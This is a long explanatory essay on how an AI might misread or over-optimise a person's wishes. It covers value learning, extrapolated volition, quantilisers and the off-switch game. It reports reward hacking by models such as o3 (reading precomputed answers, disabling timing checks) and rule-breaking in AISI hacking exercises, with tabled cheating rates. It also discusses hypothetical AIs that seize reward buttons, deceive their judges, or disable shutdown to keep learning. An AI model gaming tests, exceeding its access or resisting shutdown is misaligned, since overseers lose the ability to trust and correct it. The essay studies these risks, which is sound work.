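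Bensinger was writing about an AI that starts out simple and improves itself. Its programmers might hope to avoid specifying good values themselves by telling it to work them out and adopt them once it is clever enough. But they have to write that instruction in code while the AI is still too simple to know what they mean by it. The mature AI would understand what they meant but still pursue what they wrote. Barnett points out that such an AI obeys its stated objective exactly and ignores only the intention behind it.

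MIRI's defenders also argue that an AI's understanding would improve faster than its goals, because false beliefs lead to errors that training can correct. An AI that reasons badly about chemistry will probably reason badly about economics too, so training it to succeed at almost anything tends to correct the fault. Training doesn't correct unwanted goals in the same way, because an AI that cares nothing for Ana can forecast the economy as well as one that cares about her a great deal. Developers therefore have to instil the goals they want deliberately, while much of the understanding develops along with general ability.

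Critics of this explanation reply that developers control what training corrects. If half of a model's training examples reward good conduct, training penalises bad conduct as much as factual error. Developers can also make the corrections finer as the model improves. A model that has learned never to lie will be penalised when it betrays a refugee to their persecutors by telling the truth, and will learn the exception.

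But training can reward only what a model does. Suppose an AI wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible and believes that pleasing its trainers is the best way to be allowed to. It will earn the same rewards as an AI that simply wants to please them. The trainers also can't penalise a takeover after it has succeeded. The pi example shows that an AI with an unwanted goal can behave well in training, but not how often training produces such a goal, which is what the two sides disagree about.

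### A judge that anyone can consult

Barnett answers Bensinger's slogan by arguing that a usable judge of outcomes is worth more than mere understanding, though he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. An AI that only understood human values could lie about them or keep silent. If a model openly judges which outcomes are good, people can build its judgments into another system. Developers would then have to make an AI care only about one function, which they could point to, rather than about everything in Ana's life.

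If developers can aim an AI at a complicated goal by pointing it at a judge, the complexity of human values matters less than Yudkowsky's essay on wishes suggests. Complexity isn't the only difficulty, because developers who couldn't aim at all would almost certainly miss even a simple goal. A goal that took only 50 bits to write down would be one of about a quadrillion strings of that length.

In a later exchange with Barnett, Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect a function directly to an AI, because the function has to exist physically somewhere. If the judge is a person who presses a button, an AI that experiments to find out what controls its reward will discover that it can drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Replacing the person with a language model doesn't obviously help, since the AI might give the model false descriptions of its own actions. Yudkowsky also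 thinks that even a perfect judge would leave the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any particular goal.

Barnett replied that checking work is usually easier than doing it, and that people can use tools without goals of their own to help them monitor a powerful AI. He expects the supervisors to stay in control. That seems reasonable for an assistant somewhat more capable than its supervisors, but much less clear for a superintelligence that can rearrange their surroundings. The exchange did not resolve that second case.

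### Models that act against intentions they can state

Real systems now provide evidence on the gap between knowing what a user wants and doing it. Most of it comes from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on software and AI research tasks, found many cases of cheating by OpenAI's model o3. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the running test for the correct answer, which the scoring code had already computed, and returned it. The program also disabled the mechanism the test needed to time it accurately. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans matched the user's intention, it answered "no" every time.

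METR ran another task 20 times with each of several prompt wordings. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way or not to cheat had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. METR knew of only one comparable case among the people who had attempted its tasks, even though they were paid more for better scores. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late.

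These results fit Bensinger's slogan quite well, but only for a narrow range of behaviour. On one large set of METR's tasks, o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs. It cheated far more often on a set where it could usually read the whole scoring function, including one task on which it cheated every time. METR thinks its tests are more like the training that teaches models to get high scores than the training that teaches them to follow instructions. It also concedes that its high-stakes prompt was somewhat contrived, so o3 might have acted differently if it had believed the stakes were real.

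Later research suggests that models may not always know when they are breaking the rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers hacking exercises with rules about which systems a model may attack. Every model tested tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models said their actions were wrong in less than half of cases. They often described the actions as allowed, and AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. In other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

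A mistake in the set-up made one of AISI's exercises impossible to solve. The model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review by MIRI (2026), describes agents that mention in their reasoning an instruction not to cheat, then ignore it.

Telling a model that a particular shortcut is unacceptable may not be enough either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, showed AI agents a teammate's cheat and varied only whether it was labelled as accepted or rejected. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled as accepted, and most still copied it when it was labelled as rejected.

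The newest figures vary greatly between models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deletes a large file that another team is still using. The table adds four results from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

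| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These percentages measure what the agents did. They don't reveal how many of the agents could have said that the user would object.

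Greater ability doesn't reliably make a model do what was meant. NIST, the US standards agency, describes an experiment in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic gave models impossible versions of common tests. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. AISI found no clear trend with capability and suspects that the details of training matter more.

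OpenAI's recent models support AISI's explanation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly available model it had tested. OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and its successor now has the lowest rate in Gray Swan's test. The three tests differ, so their results can't be used to measure the improvement, but they suggest that a developer can make a model cheat much less.

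This supports the optimists' view, but METR raised a reservation in 2025. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR would prefer that developers fix the scoring so that the cheat no longer works. A low rate of cheating in a test is therefore most reassuring when the testers can recognise every kind of cheating that matters, which gets harder as models become more capable than the people checking them.

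### From ordinary requests to extreme outcomes

Even a model that cares about doing what people mean, and judges ordinary requests very well, could misjudge the plans a superintelligence would find.

A judge might seriously overrate one plan in 10,000. If developers tested it on 1,000 ordinary plans, they would have about a 90% chance of finding no mistakes. A search through a billion plans would include about 100,000 that the judge overrates. Most of these may be mediocre plans that it mistakes for decent ones, which would do no harm because better plans would beat them. But a terrible plan that the judge rated above all the others would win. The result of the search can therefore depend on the judge's worst mistake, which a test on typical plans is unlikely to reveal.

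Mistakes are probably more common among strange plans than among ordinary ones, although the example assumes they are equally common. A language model learns its judgement from what people have written, and people have written very little about towns that a superintelligence builds to need one particular resident. Developers can't easily check the model's judgement of such a town either. They can tell that a model judges ordinary requests well because they agree with its answers, but many would have no settled opinion about the town.

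Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement. He adds that Yudkowsky never demanded it in his essay on wishes, and asked only for the judgements that the wisher would make. That reading of the essay seems right, but Armstrong's siren worlds deceive human inspectors, so a judge exactly as good as a person could be deceived in the same way.

An optimist could reply that a model with good judgement would recognise an unfamiliar plan and ask about it, or would never search so widely for a woman who only wanted company in the evenings. Many people would consider that part of understanding her. But this reply drops the assumption that the AI pursues her wish as hard as it can.

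### Ana and an AI that knows what she means

Suppose Ana tells her wish to an AI that reads requests as Anthropic's constitution describes. Her immediate wish is for company, and her underlying aim is probably to have people in her life who like her. She also wants her mornings free and her sister to keep her job, though she doesn't say so. In the long term, it is in her interest to have friendships that would survive if she stopped using the AI. The AI suggests a regular Sunday call, finds a choir that meets in the evening, and asks whether she would like to go with a neighbour who sings.

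An AI that did what Ana meant would reject the secret rent discounts, the dismissal of her sister and the month spent persuading her that other people are tiring. Almost anyone would say that she didn't mean any of these, and today's language models would very likely say so too. If the AI acted on that judgement, it would avoid most of the disasters in the genie stories.

Its developers could still spoil this by also training the AI to raise the score Ana gives each evening, since this kind of training can teach a chatbot to flatter its users. The AI might then discover that paid visitors raise the score. If her sister asked whether Ana would want them, it might truthfully answer "no", as o3 did, and go on paying them. Even at 0.8%, the lowest rate of cheating in Gray Swan's test, an AI that did one similarly tempting task a day for Ana would cheat about 29 times in ten years. That would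 be a nuisance in an assistant that books tickets, but a superintelligence might need to cheat only once to change her sister's life.

Even if the AI did exactly what Ana meant, that would leave some plans undecided. The AI could openly offer her sister a wonderful job on the next street, knowing that her sister would accept, be glad of it and gradually lose touch with her current friends. Ana had no intention either way, because she had never thought about whether her sister should come.

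## The view that the AI should serve what the person would want on reflection

Ana has never thought about whether her sister should come, but she would probably reach an opinion if she had a few weeks to reflect and an accurate picture of how her sister's life would change. One proposal is therefore that the AI should work out what Ana would want after such reflection, and serve that. These idealised preferences would include her answers to questions that have never occurred to her.

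People often correct one another's wishes like this. If a customer with a nut allergy orders a dish that the waiter knows contains nuts, the waiter doesn't simply bring it. Difficulties arise when the corrections are large.

### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a request that needs only a very small correction. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his "decision" and calls box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was, his "volition".

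Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle how to help him. A friend could tell him where the diamond is, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him open the wrong box so that he takes more care next time.

Yudkowsky then extends the correction beyond single facts. He defines a person's extrapolated volition as what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished they were, and had grown up further with other people. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

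The AI would build a detailed model of Fred's mind and predict what he would think after, say, a year of reflection or fifty years of growing up, without having to put him through any of it. A long comment on a LessWrong article by Muehlhauser and crazy88 explains the basic operation. The AI models how a person makes decisions, separates their values from their beliefs, substitutes its own more accurate beliefs, and runs the model again. Someone about to drink bleach, thinking it is water, would then ask for water. Separating values from beliefs is the hard part, because behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish a person's values from their mistakes, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

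### Distance, spread and muddle

Distance is one of three terms Yudkowsky uses for how far an AI can rely on an extrapolation. It means how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and how unreliable the steps towards it were.

| Distance | How the person would react to the result | Possible example for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | It is their actual decision | She wants to stop being lonely |
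| Short | They would readily agree once they heard it | She misses her sister more than company in general |
| Medium | They would need long education and argument, and would then find it obvious | She wants to overcome her shyness more than she wants company that suits it |
| Long | They would find it incomprehensible | She wants something for which nobody yet has a concept |

Spread is how unpredictable the result is. If Ana has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the AI cannot predict, her volition about bananas has some spread. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Ana would not want the banana if she got it but would complain if she didn't.

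These terms have no units, and Yudkowsky expected to replace them with something better. He still draws the practical rule that a distant or uncertain extrapolation should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a person's far wiser future self would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI should not fill the person's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the extrapolation's results are too chaotic, an early version of the AI should stop and ask its programmers.

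Yudkowsky designed this for humanity as a whole and opposed starting from separate individuals. One of his reasons also applies to a single person. An AI that extrapolated only what is already in a six-month-old baby's mind might never find a wish to grow up, because that expectation comes from the parents, so it might produce an extremely capable infant.

Yudkowsky first treats the rule about preventing and causing as a fixed part of the design, but by the end of the essay he treats it as a guess at what people would choose. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends the target only to developers who trust their ability to align an AI perfectly.

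### One adviser for every possible life

Philosophers had been refining a similar idea since the nineteenth century. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a person's future good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every option. Richard Brandt, John Rawls and others developed such full-information accounts in the 1970s. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information and reasoned without error.

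Muehlhauser and crazy88 use a trip to the cinema to illustrate the problem that the phrase "want themselves to want" solves. Someone who wants to see a film should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of them would not want to look it up, because they would already know. The informed version therefore has to act as an adviser, choosing for someone who lacks its knowledge.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the approach unworkable. The adviser has to know what each possible life would be like for Ana, and the only way to know some lives is to live them. But living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. In Sobel's example, nobody can experience every first kiss they might have had, because after one, the rest would no longer be first kisses. Connie Rosati, David Velleman and Don Loeb raised related doubts about whether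 one person could take in all these lives.

The adviser could perhaps live a life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But an adviser who also remembered raising six children might look back on fifty years alone as bleak, even if Ana had been content during them. Sobel adds that the process might drive the adviser insane. It could also leave the adviser so used to perfection that Ana's real life seemed not worth living, much as people sometimes feel about their own lives after a disabling accident.

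Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI needs only an estimate of Ana's good that is accurate enough to act on, not a definition that works in every case. They suggest a parliament, an idea borrowed from Bostrom, in which the AI simulates many versions of Ana that developed along different paths and lets them vote and trade. Each version lives only one life, so none needs amnesia. They concede that no member could compare all the lives, that the model doesn't clearly resolve the worry about Ana's life seeming worthless, and that if most paths led to madness, the mad versions would outvote the others.

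A parliament can also leave the outcome to whoever arranges the votes. Suppose three versions of Ana rank three plans.

| Version | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana who joined a choir early | Choir | Sister nearby | Solitude |
| Ana who moved back to her family | Sister nearby | Solitude | Choir |
| Ana who spent years travelling alone | Solitude | Choir | Sister nearby |

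The choir beats having her sister nearby by two votes to one, having her sister nearby beats solitude, and solitude beats the choir. If the AI puts two plans to the vote and then sets the winner against the third, the third plan always wins. Trading could break the deadlock if one version cared much more than the others, but the AI would need a way to compare how strongly each version cares.

### Why a wish she doesn't have should count

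Even a single, sane adviser with clear advice would need some authority over Ana. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) sets out and answers David Enoch's argument that the usual reason for improving a judge is missing here. People replace the battery in a watch because there is a correct time and a fresh battery helps the watch to show it. If the watch determined the time, whatever it showed would be right, and there would be no reason to replace the battery. Full-information accounts hold that a person's desires determine what is good for them. So, on Enoch's argument, either Ana's actual desires already determine what is good for her, which is implausible because people often want things that turn out badly for them, or the idealisation must be tracking a good that is independent of what she wants.

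Sobel replies that there is a fact to track, namely what each option would be like. If Ana wants to live in a shared house because she imagines it as a long dinner party, she wants the imagined house rather than the real one. Giving her an accurate picture makes her desire a response to the real house. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate and vary the order of the flavours, and they can do this without knowing or caring which flavour the taster will prefer. The result does not have to feel imposed either, since someone who would love butter pecan has a real connection with it before tasting it.

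This seems a good answer about information, though Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But most proposals correct more than information. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses eight cases that make idealisation attractive, and only one is a plain mistake about how to get what someone wants: a man wants his puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a robot without feelings. In another case, a woman wants her colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't want this. Most people would side with the wish, but both are her desires, and accurate information doesn't show why the wish should win.

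Ana could give the AI some authority to correct her mistakes by asking it to, as people ask a doctor or an accountant. Her present wishes would then support the corrections, but probably only within limits, and she may never have considered what those limits are.

### How the path affects the result

The ice-cream testers vary the order of tasting so that order doesn't matter, but Carlsmith doubts that anyone can do the same with a life. The order in which a person reads two books, has two experiences or meets two friends might change the values they end up with, even if they eventually encounter both.

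In one of his examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to them. The novel contains no false statements or errors of logic. The altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but afterwards they would say that it had opened their eyes. The extrapolation favours the altruist's judgement if it leaves the novel out and the egoist's if it includes it. More facts would not settle which judgement is right, because the altruist already knows exactly what the novel would do.

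Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with the suggestion that we distrust any persuasion that would have worked equally well for any conclusion. This test excludes an orator who could convince people of anything. But it would also exclude the way people come to love whichever town they grow up in, which few would call manipulation. And it would miss a message that takes over its audience because of its particular content.

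Full information could also turn a person into something hard to recognise. Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny flowing machines. Galaxy Joe says this world is a bit like happiness, or abstract jazz, and probably not conscious. When Carlsmith is drawn to a world of happy puppies instead, Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing it would be a ridiculously severe mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong, and suspects there may be no fact of the matter.

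The final version's approval of the process can't settle this. As Pettigrew objected, a manipulated person may approve only because of the manipulation. A further check doesn't help much either, because it might be mistaken and need checking too.

Different ways of reflecting might still lead Ana to much the same conclusions, and even differing conclusions could overlap a good deal. Carlsmith thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing so would be a mistake for him whatever else those versions disagree about. Likewise, nearly every version of Ana would probably object to the AI getting her sister dismissed. Idealisation can therefore rule out many bad plans without identifying a best one.

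### Letting the actual person choose

If reflection has several reasonable endpoints, Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, would let the actual person choose among them. Each ideal self offers a coherent plan for living, and the person decides which one to trust, roughly as a voter chooses a representative who then uses their own judgement.

Horne argues that the actual Ana can choose among the idealised versions of herself, even though she was idealised because she is ignorant and inconsistent. The idealisation has already removed the plans that rest on false beliefs or muddled reasoning, and those that remain are equally rational, so nothing is wrong with Ana choosing by preference. This works if she can understand the candidates. She could choose sensibly between an Ana who sings in a choir and one who moves abroad, but it is much less clear whether she could choose between two Anas with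 brains the size of galaxies.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested moving in small steps, with the person approving each one before taking the next. Ana might first get a good night's sleep, then some facts about her sister's life, then a month to think, and decide after each what kind of reflection to do next. An advantage over jumping straight to the end is that she can still follow what is happening. But if each step preserved 99% of what she cared about and the losses compounded, a hundred steps would leave about 37%. The reader expected the method to fix the most obvious problems and then run into hard questions about which kinds of reflection are best.

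More radically, Carlsmith treats ideal selves as advisers whom a person may consult and overrule. A friend of his was distressed at the thought that his ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self and the process that produced it. On this view, what Ana would want under ideal conditions is one more fact for her to consider, and what she values is partly up to her. She is therefore not bound by what her ideal self wants, but a superintelligence has no complete target to maximise, because she has not yet made many of the decisions that would define that target.

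### When the AI runs the reflection

So far the extrapolation has been something the AI only predicts. Yudkowsky wanted to define it precisely enough that its result would be a matter of simple fact. If the definition leaves anything open, however, the AI has to choose how to settle it, and under strong optimisation it can use that choice to raise its score.

Suppose a simulated Ana reads ten books before she decides how she wants to live, and one in a million of the 3,628,800 possible reading orders would turn her into a convinced hermit. An AI that picked an order at random would almost certainly miss the three or four that do this. But an AI that scored itself on how well it satisfied the resulting Ana would have a reason to look for them, because a hermit is easy to satisfy and the AI could score well by leaving the real Ana alone for the rest of her life.

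In the previous account of Ana's December, the month of persuasion took place in her own life, where she or her sister might have noticed it, but here the AI changes only its model of her. Carroll and colleagues' comparison with inaction covers only the real person's preferences, so it would not detect the change. Fixing the target in advance as one version of her, which they call privileged reward, offers no protection if the AI works out that version, and the simulated hermit would also approve of the reading list.

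Yudkowsky recognised a form of this danger in human programmers. If their first definition of extrapolation fails, he would let them try about three in total, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future. By the same measure, an AI that could put ten books in any order would have nearly 22 bits. Any search among definitions should be small, and should accept an adequate result rather than seek the best one.

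Designers could reduce the danger by giving the prediction to a separate system that gains nothing from any particular answer. It could draw many reading orders at random and report only what most of the predicted versions of Ana agreed on. Somebody would still have to choose the ten books, and the system might still be wrong about her. A very detailed simulation of Ana might also itself be a person, and Yudkowsky worried that forbidding such simulations could bias the results.

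### Whether her horror counts

Suppose the AI honestly predicts the life Ana would want on reflection and shows it to her, and she is horrified. Yudkowsky expects something like this even if all goes well. He imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000. Some would be appalled that the federal government had ended slavery in every state, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. Their horror would reflect their own moral limitations, and he asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future.

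*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* rejects such a veto for a single life, arguing that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, not on how they would have felt had they never led it. This fits many ordinary changes well, since a teenager's disgust at the thought of a quiet suburban life is a poor guide to whether they will enjoy one at forty. But under the same principle, Ana's contentment after being persuaded would count in full and her earlier objections would not count at all, so the principle can't be enough when the AI can produce the contentment.

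Even if nobody manipulates Ana's reflection, its conclusions could still horrify her as she is now. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped people's values for reasons unrelated to whether those values are correct, and that people should therefore trust them less. Some philosophers use such an argument against self-interest but not against impartial concern for everyone. On reflection, Ana might decide that she loves her sister specially only because evolution made her favour relatives, and ask the AI to treat her sister like any stranger. The actual Ana would probably find that monstrous. Dale and Saad note that these arguments are extremely controversial but could change an AI's values even if they are unsound.

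Ana's horror could come from ignorance, or it could be her best evidence that the extrapolation has gone wrong. It deserves more weight if it persists after she has heard the reasons, and less if she can name a false belief behind it. Yudkowsky's firm rule for one human helping another is that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. He does not apply the rule fully to a genie. He thinks a genie that warned Fred his wish would kill him, and then granted it when he insisted, would be little better than a murderer.

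That is a good reason for an AI to refuse a fatal wish, but not a reason to force Fred into a life he rejects. Yudkowsky considered having a "Last Judge" look at the final outcome and answer only yes or no before the AI acted. Ana could be that judge for a plan that affects only her life, and her refusal would stop it even if her ideal self approved. Like the Americans of 1800, she would lose some good futures this way, and the veto would not protect her from a bad future that looked attractive in the preview.

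### What Ana would get

A cautious AI that followed this view would start with the conclusions Ana would readily accept, so it too would suggest calling her sister. It might tell her that she usually enjoys an evening out once she gets there, so that she could consider this when she was next invited. If she said she wished she were less shy, it could help her with that, slowly enough that she could change her mind.

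The AI would do much less about conclusions Ana would reach only after very long reflection. Even if most versions of her, after ten thousand years of thought, would want her to give up human company for something like Galaxy Joe's machines, the AI would not build them. It might still avoid destroying whatever those versions would need, if she would lose little now by it.

The question of her sister's job would remain difficult. Suppose 60% of the simulated Anas want the AI to arrange the job offer and 40% think their sister would be happier where she is. An AI told to follow the majority would arrange it, while one that gave weight to the disagreement would leave the decision to Ana, who could ask her sister.

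## The view that preferences should guide but not be maximised

An AI that lets Ana make the decision about her sister gives up whatever it could have gained by arranging the job itself. Several researchers think a safe AI should be designed to accept such losses. In their view, the danger in the thought experiment comes from the instruction to pursue the wish as hard as possible. An imperfect account of Ana's preferences might do little harm if the AI used it only as a guide.

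### Picking at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantiliser as a way for an AI to improve on ordinary behaviour without going to extremes. It starts from a baseline that gives the probability of each possible action, for example how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random in proportion to its baseline probability. At *q* = 1 it imitates the baseline. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it behaves more like a maximiser limited to the actions in the baseline.

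This rule limits the harm the AI can do, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Let D(*a*) be the baseline probability of action *a*. The quantiliser discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, then scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, which multiplies them by 1/*q*. Its probability of taking any particular action is therefore

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, including harm that the utility function omits, and suppose that this is never less than zero. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

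Σ Q(*a*) *c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) · Σ D(*a*) *c*(*a*)

The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's result, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

Suppose a helper might try any of 10,000 plans for Ana, all equally likely, and *q* is 0.01. The quantiliser keeps the 100 highest-scoring plans and picks one at random. One of the 10,000 plans would do a million units of harm and the rest would do none, so the helper's expected harm is 100 units. If the harmful plan is among the top 100, the quantiliser has a 1% chance of picking it, so its expected harm is 10,000 units, 100 times the helper's. A maximiser would always pick the harmful plan if it had the highest score, causing a million units of harm.

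The rule also makes the AI unlikely to build an unlimited maximiser, which a capped score does not rule out. People trying to help a lonely friend almost never build one, and a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 would be at most 100 times as likely to do so as they are.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested the idea in three simple computer games. Each program received a flawed score and recordings of people playing. In one game, a simulated robot was meant to hop along, but the score rewarded leaning forward, so a maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In another, a maximiser trapped a pinball between two bumpers, where it could earn points indefinitely. Quantilisers did better at the real task than maximisers in all three games. But they clearly beat imitation of the recordings only in the hopping game, at *q* = 0.01, and did somewhat worse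 than imitation in the other two. The bound limits how much worse than the baseline a quantiliser can do, but does not guarantee that it will do better.

### When ordinary behaviour is a poor guide

The bound depends on how safe the baseline is. If ordinary helpers cause a disaster once in 10,000 attempts, a quantiliser with *q* = 0.01 could cause one as often as once in 100. If each acted once a day for a year, the helper would have a 4% chance of causing at least one disaster, and the quantiliser up to a 97% chance.

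Chains of choices are a more serious problem. Suppose a dangerous scheme needs three steps, and a person would take each of them once in a thousand times, and so complete the scheme once in a billion times. A quantiliser that chose each step separately could make each one 100 times as likely, and so complete the scheme once in a thousand times. Each step stays within the bound, but the whole scheme becomes a million times as likely.

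The remedy is to treat a whole course of action as a single choice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops this idea for Markov decision processes with a finite number of states, where the quantiliser picks an entire policy instead of one action at a time. The factor of 100 then applies to everything the AI does. But choosing from the best hundredth provides less than seven bits of optimisation, and if that is spread over a year, Ana might hardly notice the difference between the AI and an ordinary helper.

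The derivation also assumed that harm is never negative. *When to use quantilization* explains why this matters for an AI with far-reaching effects. Suppose one ordinary plan has a hidden harm of a million units and another, equally likely, has a hidden benefit of a million. The hidden effects of ordinary behaviour then average zero, which looks safe. But if only the harmful plan scores well enough to make the top hundredth, the benefit no longer offsets the harm for the quantiliser. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. A superintelligence whose actions could affect the distant future would be in roughly that position.

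A quantiliser also needs someone to supply its baseline. Developers of language models already do something loosely similar to quantilising when they penalise a model during training for departing from an earlier version that only predicts text. This penalty is weaker than a quantiliser because the model can still choose the single action that scores best after the penalty, and that action could do enormous hidden harm. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the method also becomes unreliable for advanced AI if the earlier version is itself a learned prediction of how a trustworthy person behaves. In an unfamiliar situation, an uncertain predictor has to give some probability to things the person would never do. The paper reports signs of this problem in a language model, although the systems of the time were too weak to show the full failure. It proposes a different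 principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do", under which the AI would avoid any action the trustworthy person might not take.

### Asking before acting

Russell's remedy is to keep the AI unsure of what the person wants, so that it has a reason to ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) models this with a robot considering an action whose value to a person, *U*, it doesn't know. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

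Russell illustrates the game with an assistant that might book its user an expensive hotel. It estimates that the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, she agrees whenever the value is positive, which happens 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so the assistant asks.

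Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this always works if the person never makes a mistake. The advantage of asking over the best alternative is

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0) }

The first term is what asking adds compared with switching off, and the second is what it adds compared with acting at once. For the hotel they are 18 and 8, so the advantage is 8. The advantage can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

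The advantage of asking shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that puts the value of the booking between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. If the user gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the value of asking falls to 40.5 − 41ε, so the assistant stops asking once she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time. People give wrong answers because they mishear, lie, or deceive themselves. In the choice-blindness experiments, many people defended answers they had never given, so the error rate for questions about unfamiliar plans seems likely to exceed 1.2%.

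An AI that expects such errors may still listen. In Neth's example with a 2% error rate, the assistant loses nothing by hearing the user's answer, but it books the hotel whatever she says. Ignoring her answer might be reasonable, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an AI with strange initial beliefs about Ana would be just as confident in overruling her. Russell's proposal was meant to spare developers from having to write down her preferences correctly, but they may instead have to get the AI's initial beliefs about those preferences right.

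### After the AI has finished learning

The off-switch game involves a single decision, but a real AI could resist being switched off, study the person for longer, and act later. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains the consequences.

Suppose the AI thinks Ana wants either one close friend or a wide circle of acquaintances, with equal probability. It scores 100 if it gives her the right one and 0 if it gives her the wrong one, so its expected score from acting now is 50. If she switches it off, she will pursue what she wants herself, less efficiently, for a score of 70. The AI would therefore rather let her switch it off than act now. But if it disabled the switch, watched her for a month and then acted on what it had learned, it could expect perhaps 98. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from Ana, which it can do with or without obeying her.

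In this example Ana would end up with what she wanted. But if the AI's rule for learning about her is wrong, more observation makes it dangerously certain of the wrong target. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People try to switch it off and point out that it doesn't know their favourite colour. It asks them, learns that the colour is red, kills everyone and makes red paperclips. An AI that can foresee how its learning will end has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

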